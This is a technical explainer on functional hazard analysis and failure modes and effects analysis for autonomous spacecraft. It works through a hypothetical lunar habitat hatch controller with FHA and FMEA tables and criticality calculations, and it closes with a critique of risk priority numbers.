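# Functional hazard analysis and failure modes and effects analysis in the safety assessment of autonomous space systems

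## Hazards, failures and autonomy in spacecraft

Functional hazard analysis (FHA) and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) are methods for identifying how a machine could hurt someone before it goes into service. In an FHA, the analyst considers what would happen if the machine failed to perform one of its functions, or performed it wrongly or at the wrong moment. An FMEA starts from the machine's parts, and the analyst works out how each one can fail and where the damage would spread. Engineers developed both methods for machines in which people made the important decisions. Many spacecraft now detect a problem, choose a response and carry it out without human involvement, so the analyst has to examine the spacecraft's decision-making as well as its hardware.

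### Terms

The vocabulary is close to everyday English, which causes trouble, because engineers use several of the words more narrowly than other people do.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to injury, death or loss of the vehicle, whether or not anything has failed | Pure oxygen fills a cabin that contains flammable material. |
| Fault | Any undesired system state | Sensor noise makes a healthy spacecraft register an emergency. |
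| Failure | An item ceases to perform its intended function | A coolant pump stops. |
| Failure mode | The particular way in which an item or function fails | A pressure regulator leaks when it should be shut. |
| Severity class | A rank for how bad the consequence is | Loss of cabin air with people aboard ranks as catastrophic, and loss of a reading lamp does not. |
| Failure tolerance | The number of failures a system can suffer without the catastrophic event occurring | A cabin with two fans, either of which can move enough air, tolerates one fan failure. |
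| Time to effect | The time from the onset of a fault or hazardous condition until its harmful consequence | A thruster that sticks open during docking can cause a collision within seconds. |

These meanings follow NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft, which Bayt (2024) sets out for missions beyond low Earth orbit in *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards*. "Fault" is a broader term than "failure". NASA (2023), in its technical requirements for human-rating, counts software and operational anomalies as faults, and notes that a fault at a low level of a system can become a failure at a higher level. Bajwa, in *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, gives a real example of each. The Kepler space telescope repeatedly entered safe mode, a minimal protective state, because noisy sensors set off false alarms. On the Saturn probe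 Cassini, a regulator actually leaked when controllers first pressurised the propellant tanks, a month after launch, and engineers had to redesign the onboard fault protection around the leak.

Failure tolerance is easy to overcount. Bayt excludes emergency equipment from the count because a fire can spread faster than an extinguisher can put it out. Copies of the same item may also add little failure tolerance. For example, identical software on several computers can encounter the same unexpected condition simultaneously.

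### Two methods and the assessment they feed

In a functional hazard analysis (FHA), the team lists the spacecraft's functions, such as holding cabin pressure or pointing the antenna, and works downwards from each one. The team considers what would happen if the function were lost, performed incorrectly, performed late or activated without a command, and gives each case a severity class. This work can start when the spacecraft is little more than a list of things it must do. It is most useful at that stage because designers can use the severity classes to see where they need a backup while adding one is still cheap.

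An FMEA works from the bottom up. The analyst takes a valve, a circuit card or a software module, lists its failure modes, and traces the effects of each up through the assembly and the system to the crew. This requires a design, so the detail comes later, as the drawings are produced. Ranking the failure modes by criticality turns an FMEA into an FMECA. An intermediate form, the functional FMEA, applies the same analysis to functional blocks before anyone has chosen the parts. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2024) lists the functional FMEA among the evidence that the agency needs at design reviews of a crewed vehicle's electronics. Functional hazard analysis and FMEA are both repeated as the design develops. Bayt asks for the first safety results at the system requirements review, when the design has barely begun, and for an update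 at each of four later reviews.

The safety assessment is the whole argument, with its evidence, that the system is safe enough to fly, and the FHA and FMEA are parts of it. An FHA can establish that losing cabin pressure is catastrophic without identifying which seal or line of code might cause the loss. An FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss combinations of failures, and it is of little use for hazards that arise while every part works. Bayt therefore calls for both top-down and bottom-up analyses, along with human error analysis and test results. Calculated probabilities of losing a crew depend on assumptions, and Bayt does not accept them as sufficient proof of safety.

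FMEA is the older method. The US military issued a written procedure for it in 1949, the year to which a reader commenting in Quality Digest (2024) dates the method. It spread with the aerospace programmes of the 1960s. For Apollo, NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) focused the analysis on the hardware that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced two military standards of the 1970s. It describes an FMEA followed by a criticality analysis, which together identify the single failures that can cause a system to fail and rank every failure by severity. The department cancelled the standard in 1998. Richard Harpster, another reader commenting in Quality Digest, attributes the cancellation to the standard's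 ineffectiveness, but the notice Harpster quotes only refers users to other documents. Harpster also says that military customers still ask for the old standard.

FHA comes from civil aviation, where manufacturers must show regulators that the more severe a failure's consequences, the less likely the failure is. ARP4761, an industry guideline from 1996, made FHA the first step in assessing the safety of a new aircraft.

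### Automation and autonomy

NASA's *Autonomous Systems* (2018) distinguishes automation, which needs outside direction such as a pre-planned set of instructions, from autonomy, in which a system directs itself towards a goal and can operate without external control. A thermostat, for example, is automated because it follows a rule that somebody fixed in advance, whatever the circumstances. IEEE, the engineers' association, emphasizes decisions. An autonomous system compares the available actions with its goals and acts under uncertainty, without waiting for a human to confirm.

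The line between automation and autonomy is blurred in practice. Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025) treat autonomy as a sliding scale in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, whose autonomy lies in replacing the person who would have told it when and where to vacuum. Bajwa divides the scale into eleven levels. A spacecraft at level 0 does what the ground commands. At level 3 it has scripted responses to failures and can fall back on safe mode, and at level 4 it can plan its own trajectory and manage its own resources after a failure. The spacecraft begins to make choices rather than follow rules somewhere around level 4.

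In NASA's human-rating documents, "autonomous" means independent of Earth, so the term would cover a crew flying manually without radio contact. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, because an autonomous system may or may not use AI methods.

Safety analysis depends on whether a system follows a fixed rule or chooses its actions. An analyst can list every possible output of a fixed rule and consider when each would cause harm. A system that chooses can take a harmful action even when every component meets its specification, because its estimate of the situation is wrong or its goals omit something.

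Several pieces of software share the work on an autonomous spacecraft:

- FDIR logic (fault detection, isolation and recovery) notices a fault, confines it and restores the function, often by simple rules such as restarting a computer and switching to the spare if the restart does not help.
- A planner selects activities and puts them in an order that the available power, time and supplies allow.
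- An executive carries out the plan, issuing commands and checking that they took effect.
- A learned model gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. One example is a detector that has been through months of normal telemetry and flags whatever looks different.
- A language-model assistant is a learned model that works in text. An astronaut might ask it which procedure fits an alarm.

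How best to arrange these pieces is unsettled. In *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018) propose a vehicle system manager at the top, with each subsystem handling the faults it can and passing the rest upwards with a suggested recovery. Baker and colleagues prefer to spread autonomy through every level of the spacecraft and argue against a single central controller. The arrangement matters to the analyst because it determines where a bad decision can start and what can stop it.

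### Why decisions move on board

On missions close to Earth, people on the ground do most of the fault diagnosis. The crew of the International Space Station can draw on more than 85 specialists in 22 console disciplines, with roughly 660 years of combined console experience (NASA, 2022). Badger and colleagues explain that designers therefore automated fault recovery mainly for launch and re-entry, when a failure could become critical faster than a person could react. In orbit, gaps in contact usually lasted less than ten minutes, so designers could leave much of the recovery to people, which kept the software simpler and cheaper.

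Spacecraft far from Earth cannot always rely on prompt help from the ground. A radio signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon but about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a reply takes as long again. Contact can also be interrupted. Badger and colleagues plan for two to three weeks of near-silence when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars, and for an hour without contact on each two-hour orbit while Mars blocks the signal. Starlust's *Healthcare on the Moon and beyond* (2026) reports that the Artemis II crew lost contact with Earth for about 40 minutes when they passed behind the Moon in April 2026.

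A crew of four cannot replace a control centre. Ground controllers today catch astronauts' mistakes in real time, but Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, expect more of the safety-critical work to shift on board as the communication delay grows. The worst cases are probably the ones nobody foresaw. Crews have a prepared response to fire, but NASA (2024), in a technical note on urgent anomalies, describes events without one. The crew must then find the cause while keeping the vehicle safe.

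Ships and habitats for Mars would be empty for most of their lives, with no one aboard to smell smoke or swap a circuit card. Badger and colleagues compared the station with what a dormant Mars ship would need, using "time to criticality", the time from the first sign of a problem until it critically affects operations if no human responds. For fire, toxic air and a hull breach, that time is seconds on the station. The dormant ship would need hours, which could be achieved with either an automatic response or a design in which trouble develops more slowly.

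The second option deserves more attention than it tends to get, because autonomy brings its own risks and not every hazard requires it. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, point out that handing control back and forth between a machine and its operator can create new sources of failure. Bayt allows that a slow-acting hazard may not require autonomy if the crew has a ship standing by to take it home.

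### An invented habitat

A hypothetical lunar habitat illustrates these ideas. It has two modules of 50 cubic metres each, with air at 101 kilopascals (kPa), the pressure at sea level on Earth. The powered hatch between them is normally open. A controller reads pressure sensors in each module and can warn the crew or close the hatch when the readings suggest a leak.

How long it has depends on the hole. Air escapes into a vacuum at the speed of sound in the opening, so if the cabin temperature stays constant the pressure falls exponentially:

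p(t) = p₀ · e^(−t/τ), where τ = V / (0.58 · A · c)

Here p₀ is the starting pressure, V is the volume of air feeding the leak, A is the area of the hole and c is the speed of sound in the cabin, about 344 metres per second. With the hatch open, both modules feed the leak and V is 100 cubic metres. A smooth hole one centimetre across then halves the pressure in about 74 minutes. A hole five centimetres across has 25 times the area and halves the pressure in about three minutes. Half of sea-level pressure is roughly the air pressure at an altitude of 5,500 metres, and the pressure in the habitat would keep falling. A ragged hole would pass less air, so these times are somewhat pessimistic.

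A warning is probably enough for the small hole, because the crew can wake, count heads, move to one module and shut the hatch themselves. The large hole leaves three minutes, which may not be long enough for them to wake up and work out what the alarm means. If the controller only warns them, or tries to close the hatch and cannot, both modules lose their air and everyone without a pressure suit dies.

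Closing the hatch saves anyone in the intact module. It also halves V, which halves the time available to anyone in the leaking module. With the larger hole, the pressure there falls by half in about 90 seconds. Escape also becomes harder as the pressure difference across the hatch grows. A difference of 10 kPa exerts a force of 10,000 newtons on a hatch of one square metre, about the weight of a small car on Earth. If the pressure holds the hatch shut, the crew cannot open it by hand against that force. If the alarm was false, the controller has separated the crew needlessly and may have injured someone passing through the hatch.

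While the hatch is open, air moves freely between the modules and the pressure drops almost equally in both, so the sensors can detect a leak but not which module has it. The readings diverge only after the hatch has closed, when someone may already be shut in the leaking module.

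## Functional hazard analysis, from functions to severities

The habitat's controller can kill someone by leaving the hatch open or by closing it. A functional hazard analysis (FHA) records such cases in a table that covers every function of a vehicle, and most of the work is deciding what belongs in each row.

### The procedure

The team works through six steps and repeats them as the design changes.

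1. **List the functions.** The list should go well beyond the vehicle's main purposes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* includes warnings, protective functions and tasks that people perform. If a function is missing from the list, its hazards will probably be missing too.
2. **Apply the deviations.** The team considers each function as lost, partial, wrong, uncommanded, too early or too late, and misleading. "Misleading" means that the function has gone wrong while the display shows it working. The ministry adds normal operation, because a function can hurt someone while working as intended.
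3. **Take each mission phase.** Losing an engine matters more during a landing than during a coast between planets.
4. **State the effect on the vehicle and crew.**
5. **Assign a severity.** Civil aviation has five classes: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect.
6. **Derive a safety requirement.** This might be a backup, a time limit, a warning or a maximum probability of failure.

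The ministry gives an example based on the 1996 version of ARP4761. The function is slowing an aircraft on the ground, and the deviation is total loss of braking.

| Phase | Does the crew know? | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing or rejected take-off | No | The aircraft runs off the runway at high speed. | Catastrophic |
| Landing | Yes | The crew choose a more suitable airport, alert the emergency services and prepare the occupants for an overrun. | Hazardous |
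| Taxi | No | The aircraft hits a terminal, a vehicle or another aircraft at low speed. | Major |
| Taxi | Yes | The crew steer clear of obstacles. | No safety effect |

(The ministry's own table has "unannunciated", meaning that the crew get no warning, in all four rows. This is presumably a slip in the two rows where the crew react.)

The same loss of braking can rank anywhere from catastrophic to harmless. A warning lowers the severity by one class on landing and by two during taxi, but only if the crew respond correctly. The original table has no column for that assumption and lists the crew's response under effects, where a reader can easily mistake it for a consequence of the failure.

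### Aviation guidance and space practice

The current civil guideline is SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), which has a European counterpart, ED-135. SAE International acknowledges that other processes may be equally effective. The guideline does not cover security threats, so a team concerned about forged commands needs a separate analysis.

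Under ARP4761A, experts complete an FHA for the whole aircraft and then for each of its systems. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues explain in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)* that the results become high-level safety requirements, supply the hazards that later analyses examine in detail, and help determine how rigorously engineers must verify each function. A poor FHA can therefore lead engineers to test an aircraft thoroughly against the wrong requirements. Mbaye and colleagues also find that the guideline specifies the fields in the table and gives examples, but has little on how to identify functions or manage a complicated set of interactions.

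Space projects use FHA within a different framework. Lumpe and Seidl (2025), in *Benefits of using functional safety in commercial space applications*, explain that space engineers work from standards for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, whereas aviation and the car industry share a tradition called functional safety. Functional safety requires a system to reach a safe state when something goes wrong, while FDIR on a spacecraft also tries to recover the system. This difference affects the severity column, because a spacecraft may have no safe state to enter. For example, if an engine shuts itself down during the orbit insertion burn, the spacecraft may fly past the planet.

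The threshold for "catastrophic" also differs. In aviation the word usually implies several deaths, while NASA's human-rating rules apply it to the death or permanent disability of a single crew member. Aviation teams then assign a target probability to each class, whereas NASA relies more on failure tolerance. In the braking example, the target for the unwarned loss during taxi is at most one in 100,000.

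### Functions that must work and functions that must not

Space engineers also classify functions as must-work, where the absence of the function is hazardous, or must-not-work, where uncommanded or untimely operation is hazardous. The same equipment often has both roles. Docking latches must engage when two vehicles meet, and must not release while the crew are moving between them. The habitat's hatch must close when there is a serious leak, but must not close on someone's arm.

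Safeguards for the two roles tend to conflict. Suppose a hatch controller misses one leak in 100 and closes the hatch falsely on one day in 100. If the designers added a second controller and let either one close the hatch, the pair would miss only one leak in 10,000, but false closures would roughly double, to two days in 100. If both controllers had to agree, the pair would miss about two leaks in 100 and close the hatch falsely on one day in 10,000. With three controllers and a majority vote, both rates would be about three in 10,000. These figures assume that the controllers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they run the same software.

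In *Analyzing Distributed Functions in an Integrated Hazard Analysis*, Morris and Massie use this sorting for power, data and software, which are spread throughout a vehicle. Massie led the integrated hazard analysis for Constellation, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Constellation's FHA fed into a wider analysis of how the crew capsule, rocket, spacesuits and ground operations could endanger one another. Analysts identified hazards during the first design cycle and added causes, controls and verification plans at successive reviews.

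A power system has some hazards of its own, such as electric shock, but it matters mainly because other functions depend on it. When a spacecraft loses power, it may also lose control of its attitude, the direction it points, and an analyst who looked only at the power system would miss this. Morris and Massie class the loss of attitude control as a primary hazard of the guidance system and a secondary hazard of the power system.

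Their method therefore starts from the functions that rely on the shared system:

1. List every must-work and must-not-work function that depends on the shared system.
2. List the hazard controls for each of those functions.
3. Trace each control through the shared system and check that controls meant to be independent stay independent.
4. Look for single events that would defeat all or most of the controls at once.
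5. Check that the shared system's own protection acts within the time to effect of every hazard involved.

Several of their detailed checks concern automatic protection that does harm. When power runs short, a spacecraft sheds load by switching off less important equipment, and the analyst has to confirm that this never removes several controls on the same hazard at once. In the habitat, a power-saving routine that switched off both the hatch motor and the alarm would leave a sleeping crew with no protection against a leak. The analyst similarly checks FDIR in the data system, since restarting a faulty computer could interrupt a control while it is needed.

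Shared systems also depend on one another. Software needs electricity, and the power system may need software to find and manage its faults. Morris and Massie follow each primary function across all its supporting systems to check whether such a circular dependency could make the function fail. They also include the crew's response time when checking whether a warning comes early enough, because an alarm can sound before the harm occurs and still leave the crew too little time to respond.

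### NASA's trial on an electric air taxi

Experienced manufacturers can start an FHA from lists of functions and hazards compiled for their previous aircraft. Wasson, Neogi and colleagues (2022) started without such lists in *Functional Hazard Assessment for the eVTOL Aircraft Supporting Urban Air Mobility*. Their hypothetical air taxi carried up to five people, including a pilot. It took off vertically on six to eight electric rotors and then flew forward on wings.

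Six people from different technical and regulatory backgrounds consulted more than twenty documents and needed several meetings to agree on four top-level functions: aviate, navigate, communicate and transport. "Aviate" means keeping the aircraft under control. The team divided the flight into eight phases. Each transition between vertical and forward flight had its own phase, because the risks differ there, and collision avoidance also had one.

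The team ranked some familiar failures as more severe because air taxis are new. Losing radio contact normally ranks as major, partly because every pilot knows the procedure. Air taxis have no settled procedures yet, and the pilot would have more to work out under pressure, so the team ranked the loss as hazardous. The same caution makes sense for a lunar habitat, because its crew and controller would have little operating experience.

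The team tested its table by writing short stories around individual failures. In one, a pilot asks air traffic control for help with an aircraft on a collision course, and the radio fails halfway through the answer. The pilot makes a sensible manoeuvre on incomplete information and nearly causes a collision. From this story, the team identified two functions it had left out, maintaining separation from other aircraft and maintaining the pilot's awareness of the situation. In another, an air taxi lands on the wrong pad near maintenance workers. The aircraft's designers could not control this hazard, because the landing site is responsible for keeping people off the pad.

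Wasson and colleagues report several difficulties. Published examples used "hazard" and "failure condition" inconsistently and put different kinds of information in the same column. The team allowed only states in the hazard column. For instance, a route planner failure is an event, and flying with an inadequate route is the hazardous state that follows. Some functions, such as maintaining awareness, belonged in several places on the list, and some deviations, such as a late seat belt, made little sense. The team also had no accepted remedy for losing power between vertical and forward flight, when the aircraft can neither hover nor glide.

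Deciding when to stop was also hard. Every safeguard is a new function that can fail, so in theory the analysis never ends. In practice, the team uses a lack of new entries as its guide for stopping, although entries can also stop because the team has run out of ideas. The trial covered only selected single failures on a piloted aircraft, so it is better evidence about the procedure than about autonomy.

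### When the function is a decision

Mbaye and colleagues point out that avoiding a storm becomes a matter of design when software replaces the pilot. When a human pilot flies into one, the usual finding is human error and the usual remedy is better training. With software in control, the FHA has to include judgements that analysts did not previously list as functions of the vehicle.

"Close the hatch if there is a leak" looks like one function, but it contains several. Wasson and colleagues divided control of the air taxi's rotors into computing a command, sending it and moving the rotors. The habitat needs a slightly different division, because its controller can have accurate readings and still misinterpret them, or interpret them correctly and choose a bad response:

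- Sensing is measuring the pressure in each module.
- Assessing is working out whether a fall in pressure means a leak.
- Choosing is selecting a response: wait, warn the crew or close the hatch.
- Acting is sounding the alarm or moving the hatch.

The deviations apply to each of these separately.

| Deviation | Sensing | Assessing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | No readings arrive. | The software reaches no verdict. | The controller detects a leak but selects no response. | The hatch stays open despite the command. |
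| Partial | One module's sensors drop out. | The software detects only large leaks. | The controller warns only one module. | The hatch stops short of its seal. |
| Wrong | A sensor reads too low. | The software mistakes normal air use for a leak. | The controller closes the hatch when a warning would do. | The motor drives the hatch the wrong way. |
| Uncommanded | (No clear meaning) | The software declares a leak during a sensor test. | The controller selects closure although it has detected no leak. | The hatch closes without a command. |
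| Too early or too late | The readings are a minute old. | The software reacts to one noisy reading, or averages for too long. | The controller waits for an approval that never comes. | The hatch closes before the last person is through. |
| Misleading | A frozen sensor keeps showing normal pressure. | The software names a leaking module without evidence. | The display gives the wrong reason for the response. | The panel shows "closed" while the hatch is ajar. |

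The sensing and acting columns would look much the same for a simple automatic hatch. Autonomy adds most to the two columns between them, where many of the listed failures can occur even when every sensor, computer and motor works.

Severity is harder to assign for these middle stages. Wasson and colleagues rank a hazard by the consequences one event away. They therefore did not rank losing the radio as catastrophic, even though it led to a near-collision in their story, because several other events had to happen in between. By the same reasoning, they ranked a wrong computation or command for the rotors as hazardous, and only wrong movement of the rotors as catastrophic.

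That rule works well when the events in between give someone a chance to step in, but it is much less convincing when they are steps in the same program. If the habitat's software wrongly detects a leak, it may command the hatch to close a fraction of a second later. Unless an independent check can stop that command, the false detection should have the same severity as the closure. Otherwise engineers would apply less rigour to the leak-detection software than to the hatch motor.

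Analyzing a decision also requires a longer list of phases. Mbaye and colleagues note that losing an uncrewed aircraft is worse over a city than over open country. Closing the habitat's hatch is harmless when nobody is aboard, inconvenient when everyone is in one module and possibly fatal when someone is alone in the leaking module, so "crew aboard" is too coarse a phase for that function. Because the number of combinations grows quickly, Mbaye and colleagues propose using simulation to help experts explore them.

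### The habitat's table

The rows below are for the invented habitat. They use aviation's names for the severity classes but NASA's lower threshold for "catastrophic". In the effects column, an analyst assumes without saying so that the crew will respond, so the assumed responses are in italics. The severity column shows the rank with and without that response.

| Deviation and phase | Effect on habitat and crew (*assumed crew response*) | Severity with / without response | Safety requirement |
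|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch does not close after a large leak; crew asleep | Both modules lose half their pressure in about three minutes. *The crew wake, gather in one module and shut the hatch.* | Major / catastrophic | A person on either side can shut the hatch by hand without power. |
| Hatch closes with a crew member on the leaking side; large leak | Pressure there halves in about 90 seconds, and the hatch may be impossible to open. *The trapped person gets into a pressure shelter.* | Hazardous / catastrophic | The controller sounds a countdown before closing the hatch, and each module has a shelter that one person can seal within a minute. |
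| Hatch closes without a command; someone in the opening | The hatch crushes an arm or a leg. *The person notices it moving and gets clear.* | Minor / catastrophic | No single failure can start the motor, and the hatch reverses when it meets resistance. |
| False leak declared during a critical operation; emergency return from a moonwalk | The hatch separates an injured moonwalker from the crew's medic. *The medic recognises the false alarm, equalises the pressure and opens the hatch.* | Major / catastrophic | The controller allows for air that the airlock uses, and the crew can equalise the pressure by hand from either side. |
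| Alarm names the wrong module; any leak | The crew may shut themselves in with the leak. *They check the gauges and realise that the alarm is wrong.* | Minor / catastrophic | The controller names a module only when the readings can distinguish between the two. |
| Hatch closes partly but the panel shows "closed"; large leak | The intact module continues to lose air. *The crew notice the gap and clear it.* | Major / catastrophic | A sensor on the seal, separate from the motor, confirms closure. |

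Without the crew's response, every row would be ranked catastrophic. The lower ranks may be justified, but each depends on a claim about people that the FHA has not tested. For the failed hatch with a sleeping crew, suppose the controller takes 15 seconds to confirm the leak, and the crew take 60 seconds to wake and understand the alarm, 60 to gather and 30 to shut the hatch. They finish after 165 seconds, about 12 seconds before the pressure has halved, and one person who is slow to wake would use up that margin.

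The assumptions also conflict, because the crew must trust the alarm when it wakes them but doubt it when it names the wrong module. Aviation regulators have become warier of such assumptions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, as the US Congress had instructed. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's regulator drew a similar lesson from the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, namely that crews may not recognise or respond to a failure as the designers expected.

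The controller could declare a false leak even if every sensor works correctly. Suppose module B has an airlock of five cubic metres, and in an emergency the crew fill it with cabin air in one minute. The air that filled 100 cubic metres now fills 105, so the pressure falls from 101 kPa to about 96 kPa. A hole 2.3 centimetres across would cause the same fall in the same time, so a controller that monitors only pressure could reasonably declare a leak.

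Closing the hatch would then seem to confirm the mistake. If it shuts when the airlock is half full, the rest of the air has to come from module B alone. Module B ends at about 94 kPa and module A at 98.6 kPa, the kind of difference a leak in module B would produce. It also puts about 4,600 newtons on a hatch of one square metre, so the row needs to include a way to equalise the pressure by hand.

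Some of the requirements in the table conflict. The countdown protects anyone on the wrong side of the hatch, but both modules lose air while it runs. With the larger hole, the pressure falls by about 4 kPa in ten seconds, which seems acceptable for a chance to escape, and by about 11 kPa in thirty seconds. Reversing the hatch when it meets resistance is more troublesome. This protects a trapped arm, but a cable lying across the opening would also make the hatch reverse, and it would then stay open while the habitat lost its air. The designers need either a hatch that can distinguish an arm from a cable or a way for the crew to force it shut, and both options add parts that can fail.

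## Failure modes and effects analysis, from parts to consequences

The habitat's FHA produced a list of safety requirements. Whether a design meets them depends on its motors, sensors and circuits, which an FMEA examines one at a time.

European space projects use ECSS-Q-ST-30-02C, *Failure modes, effects (and criticality) analysis (FMEA/FMECA)* (ECSS, 2009), which ECSS re-confirmed in June 2023. ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations to write common standards. *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024) is the counterpart for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which builds mostly uncrewed spacecraft. This handbook, GSFC-HDBK-8004, is in its first edition and is due for revalidation in August 2029. NASA lists it as active but not mandatory.

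### The worksheet

The analyst fills in one worksheet row for each failure mode of each item. The example below uses the ECSS columns for the invented habitat's hatch drive, which consists of a motor, a gearbox and the circuit that powers them.

| Column | Entry for the hatch drive |
|---|---|
| Identification number | HD-01 |
| Item | Hatch drive |
| Function | Opens and closes the hatch on command |
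| Failure mode | Does not close |
| Cause | Seized gearbox, broken motor winding or lost power |
| Phase and operating mode | Crew aboard, hatch open, large leak |
| Local effect | The hatch stays open. |
| End effect | Both modules lose their air, and the crew may die. |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Means of detection | The position sensor still reads "open" five seconds after the command. |
| Compensating provision | The crew can shut the hatch by hand. |
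| Recommended action | Test the drive every week. |
| Remarks | See the FHA row for a hatch that does not close after a large leak. |

Lindsey's version adds a "next level" effect between the local and final ones. It also separates the mechanism of a failure from its underlying cause. For example, if the failure mode is that a bearing does not move, the mechanism may be that it seized, and the cause that it lacked lubricant. The distinction is useful because better lubrication can prevent the failure, but onboard software can usually detect only the lack of movement.

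Under the ECSS rules, an end effect in one FMEA becomes a failure mode in the FMEA one level higher in the spacecraft, and a failure mode becomes a cause. The motor's supplier might list "winding breaks" as a failure mode with the end effect "motor does not turn". In the analysis of the whole drive, "motor does not turn" is the failure mode and the broken winding is its cause. This lets each company analyse the equipment it knows and pass the result to the next level up.

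Analysts can start from published lists of failure modes. The US military standard of 1980, *MIL-STD-1629A*, has a minimum list of conditions to consider. For the hatch, these are closing too early, not closing when commanded, working intermittently, continuing to drive after the hatch has shut, stopping partway and closing weakly. ECSS adds typical failure modes for common space parts. For instance, a relay can stick in either position or between the two, and a pressure sensor can give a wrong measurement.

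The phase column needs more care than it usually gets. An FMEA considers one failure at a time, so a hatch that will not close can look harmless because it affects no one during normal operation. *MIL-STD-1629A* therefore requires analysts assessing a safety or backup item to assume the emergency that calls for it. The standard also extends the analysis to a second failure when the first is undetectable. For example, a frozen pressure sensor could go unnoticed for months, so the analyst has to consider what happens if a leak follows.

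ECSS analysts rank severity by the worst potential consequence and ignore any backup, whereas Lindsey's analysts take redundancy into account. ECSS analysts then add a suffix: "SP" for a single-point failure, "R" where all the redundant items would have to fail, and "SH" for a safety hazard. If the habitat had two hatch drives, the failure of one would still be catastrophic under ECSS, with an "R". At Goddard, it could drop to a minor failure with a temporary effect if the other drive restored the function in time. The ECSS rule seems safer for an autonomous system because the backup often depends on software to detect the failure and switch over.

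An FMEA can cover more than parts. Lindsey describes an interface FMEA, which follows power, data and materials between units, and a "do no harm" FMEA, which considers only damage to a neighbouring system, such as the spacecraft that carries an instrument. A process FMEA treats each step of a procedure as an item and includes human error.

### Criticality

An FMECA gives each row a number so that engineers can decide what to work on first. The classic formula for one failure mode is

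Cₘ = β · α · λ · t

PTC's *Failure Mode Criticality*, from a maker of reliability software, defines the symbols:

- λ is the failure rate of the item, usually in failures per hour.
- α is the failure mode ratio, the share of the item's failures that take this form. The ratios for all the item's failure modes add up to 1.
- β is the failure effect probability. PTC explains it as the chance that the failure mode, once it has occurred, leads to a consequence of the stated severity.
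- t is the length of the mission phase, in hours or operating cycles.

Suppose that the hatch drive fails at a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, that 30 percent of its failures are of the "does not close" kind, that every one of them has the catastrophic effect, and that the mission lasts six months, or 4,380 hours. Then

Cₘ = 1 × 0.3 × (2×10⁻⁶) × 4,380 ≈ 2.6×10⁻³

or about one in 380. To get the criticality of the whole item, the analyst adds up the numbers for all its failure modes in the same severity class. If another 20 percent of the drive's failures leave the hatch stuck partway, also with β = 1, that mode contributes 1.8×10⁻³ and the total comes to 4.4×10⁻³.

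Because setting β to 1 assumes a leak, 2.6×10⁻³ is the chance that the drive fails in this way at some point in the six months, not the chance that someone dies. The crew are in danger if the drive has already failed when a leak begins. If the leak comes at a random moment and nobody ever tests the drive, the chance of that is about half as large, 1.3×10⁻³. If the crew tested the drive every week and repaired any failure at once, the chance would fall to about 5×10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000. The weekly test in the worksheet therefore reduces the risk to the crew more than any plausible improvement in the motor would.

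The formula also assumes a constant failure rate and a small λ, as ReliaSoft, another maker of reliability software, points out. λ is comfortably small here, but a gearbox that wears out does not fail at a constant rate. The value used for λ may also be inaccurate. *MIL-STD-1629A* makes a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, the main source of failure rates for electronic parts. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes how that handbook originally produced a single estimate by fitting a line through field data. Contracts often cited the handbook, and other sources, such as independent experiments, gradually disappeared.

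ECSS uses a coarser scale, which needs less precise data. The analyst assigns a severity number (SN) and a probability number (PN), each from 1 to 4, and multiplies them to get a criticality number (CN = SN × PN). The probability bands below are the standard's examples, and a customer can change them.

| Severity | PN 1: up to 10⁻⁵ | PN 2: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | PN 3: 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ | PN 4: above 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
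| Catastrophic (SN 4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Critical (SN 3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Major (SN 2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Negligible (SN 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

An item is critical if its criticality number (CN) is 6 or more. Failure of the hatch drive has a catastrophic effect (severity 4) and a probability of 2.6×10⁻³ (level 3), so its CN is 4 × 3 = 12. A very unlikely catastrophe has a CN of only 4, the same as a frequent but trivial failure. ECSS therefore also classes an item as critical if any of its failure modes has catastrophic consequences, whatever the CN.

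### Why risk priority numbers mislead

Many industries multiply three ratings instead of two. The risk priority number (RPN) is severity × occurrence × detection, each usually rated from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to detect.

Suppose the habitat's hatch can close on a person, and the team rates this failure 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection. A wall display that sometimes flickers gets 3, 4 and 4. The hatch scores 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 and the display 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. A team that addressed the highest scores first would fix the display before the hatch, although the hatch could kill someone.

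The basic error is to multiply ranks as though they were quantities. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" for this and other reasons. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Since only the order has meaning, the team could relabel its top two severities as 13 and 14 without changing what they stand for. The hatch would then score 52 and move above the display.

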